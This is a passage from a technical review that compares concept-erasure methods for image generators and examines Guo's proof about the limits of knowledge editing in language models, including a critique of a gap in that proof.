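Compared with ESD, CRCE cut leaks by two-thirds on listed terms and by one-third on unseen ones, and it also did less damage. The distinction between listed and unseen terms matters only for CRCE, because the other methods didn't train on the lists.

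MACE leaked less than CRCE on unseen terms but lost more neighbors, so the better choice depends on how harmful each error is and how common each kind of request is. If requests for unseen in-scope terms and for neighbors are equally common, then for each pair of requests, MACE reduces the expected harm from leaks by 0.172L and adds 0.107B in expected harm to neighbors, so it is better when L is more than about 0.6B. If requests for neighbors are 100 times as common, MACE is better only when L is more than about 62B.

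The damage figures for rival methods warrant some caution. UCE kept only 14.6% of the neighbors in this test, while Amara and colleagues measured 82.7% for similar objects. The two tests used different neighbors and judges, but the gap is very large, and the way Xue and colleagues ran the rival methods may explain some of it.

SELECT also uses a language model, but prompts it for siblings of the target and then puts these candidates through two checks. The first measures how strongly each candidate evokes words associated with the target, such as "red", "wound" and "stain" for "blood", and keeps those with the weakest associations. The second puts each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts in place of the target and uses a language model to measure how natural the result is. The best candidate becomes the replacement, and the next best go on the protected list.

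In Zhang and colleagues' tests on nine objects, siblings worked far better as replacements than the empty prompt, but a fixed, general replacement such as "sky" or "ground" worked only somewhat better. With the general replacement, the target was still recognizable in 35.6% of images when prompts used its name and 44.1% when they used synonyms. SELECT had less room to improve MACE. When they erased celebrities with MACE, using SELECT lowered recognition of the erased people from 2.5% to 1.6%, but the combined score got slightly worse because recognition of the others fell too.

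### Concept graphs and adjustable strength

*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) sets the boundary with a graph of words. It connects two words if the cosine similarity of their embeddings passes a threshold, which varies with how much similarities differ in that part of the graph. To erase a concept, the method collects the words within two steps of it and keeps the eight most strongly connected. It then deletes any word in the prompt that these words influence strongly enough, and sends the rest to the image generator. The number of steps, the number of words kept and the deletion threshold all control the radius.

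Erasing Snoopy lowered the CLIP score between his images and his name from 28.6 to 16.9, a lower score than four rival methods achieved. Images of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu had an FID of 0, which means they didn't change, as one would expect if the method deleted no words from their prompts. Without the step that selects a small cluster of words, the FID rose to 427, so the method needs this step. Selecting more than eight words did slightly more damage to other concepts.

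We can't tell much from these results about where the radius ends. The measured tests use names, so Snoopy can be removed easily by deleting the word "Snoopy". Harder tests would include a prompt describing a white cartoon beagle asleep on his doghouse and a prompt for another cartoon dog. Sample images suggest that erasing "monster" also affects mummies, zombies and hydras, which seems right. But the graph records similarity, not category, so it could also group cats with dogs.

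Semantic Surgery adjusts the strength of the edit to each prompt. It measures the cosine α between the prompt's embedding and a "concept direction", which is the embedding of the erased concept minus that of an empty prompt. It then subtracts a fraction ρ of that direction from the prompt's embedding:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β)/0.02))

The method leaves a prompt unchanged if ρ is below 0.5, which happens when the prompt's cosine similarity to the concept direction is below β, so β is the radius measured in cosine similarity. The method subtracts half of the concept direction at β and 92% at 0.05 above β. The owner sets β by comparing the cosine similarities of prompts with and without the concept, which works only if the two groups' values hardly overlap.

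Xiong and colleagues tested erasure on ten kinds of object. After the edit, the erased object appeared in 1.5% of images prompted with its name, down from 99.1%, and in 2.0% of images prompted with paraphrases, down from 87.2%. Other objects remained recognizable in 85.6% of images, down from 87.3%. Part of this success comes from a second safeguard, an image detector that checks the finished picture. If the object is still there, the method repeats the subtraction with the detected object included and draws the picture again, so the results don't show how well the cosine works by itself.

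SPM applies a similar idea to its small trained adapters, which act more strongly on prompts closer to the erased concept, so in principle distant prompts should hardly change. The measured leaks are fairly consistent, at 33% for unseen terms in Xue and colleagues' test, 34% for phrases with added attributes in SEE and 38% for reworded cat prompts in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Preservation is poor but varies widely, with 15% of neighbors kept in Xue and colleagues' test and 53% of other objects in SEE. If the similarity measure ranks a neighbor above a paraphrase, adjusting the strength can't correct the error, because the adapter will still act more strongly on the neighbor.

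### Is a perfect edit possible?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that knowledge editing can't achieve both perfect generalization and perfect locality. The argument treats one weight matrix W in a language model as a store of n facts. Each fact j has a key wⱼ, a list of d numbers, which the matrix turns into a value, vⱼ = Wwⱼ. The central assumption, called superposition, is that the model stores more facts than it has dimensions (n > d), so the keys can't all be orthogonal. Guo assumes that they nearly are, meaning that the dot product of any two different unit-length keys is at most c/√d for some constant c.

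To edit fact i, one adds a matrix D that moves its value from vᵢ to vᵢ′. This gives two requirements:

- Perfect generalization: Dwᵢ = vᵢ′ − vᵢ
- Perfect locality: Dwⱼ = 0 for every other fact j

The proof has three main steps:

1. The smallest matrix that makes the edit is (vᵢ′ − vᵢ)wᵢᵀ. It moves every other fact in proportion to the overlap between that fact's key and wᵢ.
2. One can add a correction to cancel these movements. It mustn't affect wᵢ, which leaves d − 1 free numbers in each row of the matrix.
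3. Perfect locality imposes n − 1 conditions on each row. If n > d, there are more conditions than free numbers, so some facts have to move.

Guo concludes that the average movement of the other facts is at least:

(c/√d) × (1 − d/n) × the size of the edit

The obstacle is the same one that defeats Kong and Chaudhuri's exact formula when the blocked embedding is a weighted sum of protected ones.

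However, the proof has a gap. The assumption puts an upper limit on how much keys overlap, but the conclusion needs a lower limit. Suppose wᵢ is orthogonal to all the other keys, which lie in the remaining d − 1 dimensions. This satisfies the assumption, but the smallest edit to fact i then changes no other fact. Having more facts than dimensions guarantees that some keys overlap, but not that every key does. The conclusion is reasonable if keys point in random directions, which the proof also assumes at one point.

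Even where the bound holds, it shows only that an edit can't leave every other fact unmoved. With Guo's figures for Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096, n/d = 2.1 and c = 1.1), other facts move on average by at least 0.9% of the size of the edit, which may be too little to change any answer.

Guo also derives a limit of about 13 edits for this model, after which the owner should retrain it. That number is much less certain. The derivation adds up the disturbances from successive edits as if they all pointed the same way, but in the proof their variance grows in proportion to the number of edits. Using the variance would give a limit of about 85. The limit also depends on a tolerance that Guo calibrated against measured losses, and other plausible tolerances give limits from 6 to 19.

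In Guo's experiment with the editing method ROME, the share of other facts that the model still got right fell gradually, with no sudden drop at 13 edits. It was 99% after one edit, 91% after 10, 84% after 15 and 58% after 50. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. Accuracy on neighboring facts fell by more than a quarter, but the model's average on general tests fell only from 49.9% to 47.1%.

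"Generalization" here means only giving the new value for one stored key, so the theorem doesn't show whether an edit reaches paraphrases, which may have different keys. Each paraphrase would add another condition on the same matrix and make an exact solution harder to find.

A result from Huang and colleagues is more useful for a single close neighbor. Suppose the edit must leave the neighbor's output exactly unchanged, and let s be the cosine between the neighbor's key and the edited one. For a matrix change of a given size, the largest possible effect on the edited key is then proportional to √(1 − s²). At a cosine of 0.9, this is 44% of the effect possible without the constraint, and at 0.99 it is only 14%. To get the full effect at 0.99, the owner would need a matrix change about seven times as large, which could disturb many other inputs.

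Both results apply to a change in one matrix that acts on every input. A filter or a method like Semantic Surgery can leave harmless inputs unchanged because it acts only on inputs that score above a threshold. Such a method would be perfectly general and perfectly local if every in-scope input scored above the threshold and every harmless one scored below it. In practice the scores overlap, so the owner has to choose the threshold by weighing the harm from leaks against the harm from wrong blocks.
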